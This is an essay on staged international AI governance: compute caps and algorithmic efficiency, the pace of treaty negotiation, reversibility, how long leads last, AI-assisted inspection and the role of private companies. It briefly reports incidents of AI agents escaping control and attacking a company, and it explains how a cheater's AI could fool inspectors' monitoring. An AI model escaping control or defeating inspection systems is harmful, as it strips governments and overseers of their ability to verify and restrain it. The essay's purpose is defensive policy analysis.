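A cap on training computation limits an ingredient of AI, and developers keep learning to use less of it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale of capability. Its central estimate was higher, a sixfold fall each year.

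If the computation needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a regulator who wants to hold capability constant has to lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 10^24 / *r*^*t* after *t* years:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

MIRI's draft treaty requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. At the threefold rate, a run of that size would match today's 10^24 FLOP run after a little more than four years. At the sixfold rate, it would do so after about two years and seven months, and after five years a single H100 chip could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in a day and a half.

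These figures are much less certain than they look in the table. The sixfold estimate ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. It rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, one of which gave a far higher rate than the others for reasons the researchers could not explain. It also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for large and small runs, which they lacked the data to test.

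To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap as methods improve. The same number could not also select the largest models for scrutiny, because a threshold for that purpose has to rise as the industry grows. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. The experts he cites want to raise the threshold to 10^26 because more and more models cross it.

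A gradual schedule would not cope with a sudden breakthrough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. This is one reason MIRI's draft restricts algorithm research as well as computation.

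The cap might itself slow the improvement. Developers' computing budgets have grown about fourfold a year, and the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from this growth, and less from new ideas than people assumed. If so, a cap that stopped the growth would also stop some of the gain, and the cap would not have to fall as fast as the table shows. No government has tried a cap, so this remains an inference from experiments done for another purpose.

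To keep the cap from ever being more than twice as generous as intended, regulators would have to revise it every seven or eight months at the threefold rate, and every four or five months at the sixfold rate. The cap should fall automatically on such a schedule unless the parties agree to hold it. Even then, a cap on computation suits a stage of a few years at most. Before the cap falls to an amount of computation too small for inspectors to detect, the next stage has to rely on something else, such as tests of finished models, limits on the number of chips or controls on research.

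### Years of negotiation, months of progress

On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 1.05 units above its GPT-4 (2023). At that yearly rate, models would improve by about two and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the five years that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took. Progress also seems to have nearly doubled in speed in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

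A second measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The 2025 trend implies a doubling every four or five months. But METR, which makes these measurements, warned in May 2026 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached. Both measures also combine many skills into one number. The benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and a model that scores well on them may be much less useful for office work.

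Pledges made every five years, as under the Paris Agreement, would be far too slow for AI. Even if the computation needed for a given capability fell only threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 between one pledge and the next.

The institutions that have to learn between stages may also be in worse condition by the time they need to. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects human-level AI to displace many office workers, open rifts between countries with and without access, and outpace governments just before they have to decide about superintelligence. He would still rather strengthen governments' ability to understand and respond to AI than settle those decisions now, because he thinks people know too little about superintelligence to write good rules for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules may not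 fit risks that are still unclear, while late ones have to restrain people who already have the technology and are less willing to give it up.

Diplomacy is sometimes much faster than these comparisons suggest. The final talks on the partial test ban of 1963 took less than two weeks, though they built on five years of argument. A first stage that slows AI also gives the later stages more time. So the slow jobs should all start at the beginning. Governments can register chips, pass reporting laws, test inspection methods and draft treaty texts at the same time.

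Conditions for moving to the next stage would also have to refer to what models can do, since progress is too uneven for a date to indicate much about capabilities. Ho and colleagues tested a statistical method for detecting a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained no acceleration. The method is reliable enough to trigger an early review, but much too unreliable to trigger a stricter limit automatically.

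### Errors that nobody can undo

Economists' case for gradual reform depends on being able to reverse it. Suppose a reform is equally likely to suit a country, for a gain of 100, or not suit it, for a loss of 80. If the country cannot reverse the reform, it gains 10 on average. If it can try the reform first and reverse a failure at a loss of 15, it gains 42.5 on average. These invented numbers show why experiments are attractive when nobody knows what will work.

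Now suppose that a failure the country cannot reverse costs 10,000. The trial is still worth making only if fewer than about 1 per cent of failures are irreversible. Anyone trying out a more capable AI system therefore has to be very confident that its failures will be recoverable, but the main reason for the trial is that nobody knows how the system will behave.

Climate policy has a difficult but clear way to recover from failure. The path that the UN programme now recommends would let warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and bring it down to 1.5°C by 2100, with about even odds of success. Governments would have to remove some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, equal to about eight years of current emissions, and not every ice sheet or coral reef would recover. But the effect of delay can be estimated. Mail & Guardian reports that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's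 level would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the harm from five more years without limits on AI. There is also no way to recall a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone may keep a copy.

AI developers have recovered from every failure so far, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, from which they learned a good deal. Refusing all trials would give up such evidence. Learning by trial probably remains reasonable for systems that people can shut down and whose weights stay in one place, but researchers don't know at what level of capability it stops being reasonable.

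A restriction is usually easier to undo than an advance in capability, so the economists' own reasoning favours trying restrictions early and relaxing them one at a time. Irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a frontier model, should come last.

Each stage that follows a relaxation must also last long enough for failures to be discovered. A six-month stage would have ended before anyone noticed the Anthropic breach of January 2026. Long stages are in tension with the earlier conclusion that caps need revising every few months. Governments can do both if they tighten caps quickly and relax them slowly, though the companies waiting for the relaxation will object.

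### A lead that might last

The superpowers negotiated many of their treaties when each could destroy the other, so neither expected to win by building more. According to War on the Rocks, AI may not give rivals this reason for restraint if a leader can hope to turn an advantage into a lasting monopoly. In the compliance model, a ban on something that promises near-permanent dominance needed a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting violations.

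Emery-Xu and colleagues think four arrangements could govern states' military use of AI, one of which is dominance by a single power. They note that the United States could have exploited its brief nuclear monopoly but did not, and they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever first builds transformative AI.

Recent evidence suggests that leads in AI are short. When Ho and colleagues compared models in late 2025, the top ten, from several companies, were separated by less than five months of progress at the usual rate. ChinaTalk put the Chinese lag at six to seven months. If leads stay that short, no government can count on more than a temporary advantage. But recursive self-improvement might make a lead of months permanent, and past rankings are not evidence of whether it will.

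When neither side expects a lead to last, a weaker agreement may be possible before a cap is. War on the Rocks considers one in which each side declares its largest training runs and lets the other monitor them, while both continue to develop AI. Each government would face fewer unpleasant surprises and give up little. A country that expected to pull far ahead would refuse, because warning its rival would weaken its own advantage. Governments therefore have a reason to agree early to warn each other, while the race is close. They also have a reason to limit automated AI research before ordinary training, even though the research is harder to check, because success in it could destroy the parity that the rest of the plan depends on.

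### AI on both sides of the inspection

Unlike missiles, AI systems can help inspectors check compliance, by searching satellite images and comparing chip records, but they can also help a cheater disguise a training run. War on the Rocks distinguishes three problems. The first is finding a hidden cluster of chips. The second arises when a developer splits one run among several companies or countries, so inspectors must add up the parts and work out who is responsible. The third is that better algorithms may allow a run that obeys the rules to produce a more dangerous model. A better detector helps mostly with the first.

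Better inspection methods can also make agreement harder, whereas in arms control, better seismographs mostly let governments ask for less access. If better analysis lets a rival infer more secrets from the same reports, the inspected state may release less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand further access.

Checks that are normally independent may also fail together. Rost argues that this can happen to safeguards on authority when the people using them understand far less than the system they oversee, because all the safeguards rely on the same human ability to judge. He is writing about superintelligent rulers, but the argument applies to inspectors who depend on AI. If three independent checks each miss a violation 20 per cent of the time, all three miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the inspectors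 use the same AI system to interpret all three, and a cheat can fool that system one time in ten, the chance that all three miss the violation rises to almost 11 per cent.

Inspectors can reduce this risk considerably. They can use different systems for different checks, or older systems that both sides have studied thoroughly, and some checks, such as counting chips by hand, need no AI. A cheating party's best model may still be better than anything the inspectors are allowed to use, especially if the agreement caps declared models. Simple physical checks should therefore come first and stay in place after more sophisticated ones are added. Before each new stage, a team with the most capable models available should try to defeat the inspection methods, since attacks may have improved since the last test.

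### Agreements about things that companies own

Khrushchev could order Soviet nuclear tests to stop, but an American president who promised Beijing a limit on training runs would need a law, or the consent of a few companies, to keep the promise. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that rules below the national level work only while the benefit of breaking them is smaller than the harm from the disapproval that follows, and they expect the rewards from AI to be too large for such rules to work.

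Domestic rules can also disappear between stages. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American cloud companies to report very large clusters of AI chips. Ansari regards it as proof that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to mislead. A new president revoked the order in January 2025. A foreign government that had relied on those reports would have lost them even though no company had broken a rule.

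Private ownership helps inspection in some respects. Companies have auditors, fear lawsuits and employ people who may report wrongdoing. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visit commercial chemical plants, so a treaty can reach private firms when its members pass laws to support it. There are also few companies at the AI frontier to inspect.

The economists' advice to build support for later stages applies here, and so does their rivals' warning that early winners may block them. If the first stage rewards companies that make inspection equipment or keep good records, they will lobby for the next stage. If it gives a few developers exclusive licences, they will have profits to defend and may resist both tighter limits and new competitors. Governments should therefore avoid granting exclusive privileges in the early stages, and should put reporting duties into statute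 before promising a rival country anything that depends on those duties. Any stage that covers more than American and Chinese territory would take longer, because other countries that host chips and cloud services would need matching laws.

### Where the older lessons still apply

The nuclear analogy fits AI best at the point of production. Inspectors control nuclear material partly by watching the few places that can enrich or reprocess it, and the supply of advanced chips passes through even fewer companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for powerful military technology is one that, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, stops the technology from spreading and sets norms for its use. Export controls on chips already serve part of this purpose. But such an arrangement would not restrain the leading powers, and AI would still spread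 faster than nuclear technology has under the treaty, because it runs on ordinary people's devices.

Chip-making may not stay concentrated for much longer than it takes to build meters into chips, so governments that put off registering chips until they agree on a limit could miss their best chance to enforce one.

States can also watch for large training sites from space, as they can for missile silos. This will hold as long as dangerous models need thousands of chips. Planners can rely on satellite evidence early on but should expect to rely on it less each year.

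Of the similarities between AI and earlier reforms, fear of a shared disaster is the hardest to judge. The superpowers limited nuclear weapons partly because their leaders believed that a nuclear war would ruin both countries, and an AI system that escaped control might likewise harm its maker first. The American and Chinese governments do not yet publicly agree about that danger. Leaders after 1945 had seen photographs of Hiroshima. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attack on one company by escaped software agents, which frightened specialists more than governments. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help if the two governments also used it to investigate serious incidents jointly, because neither would then have to rely on the other's account of how dangerous the technology had become.
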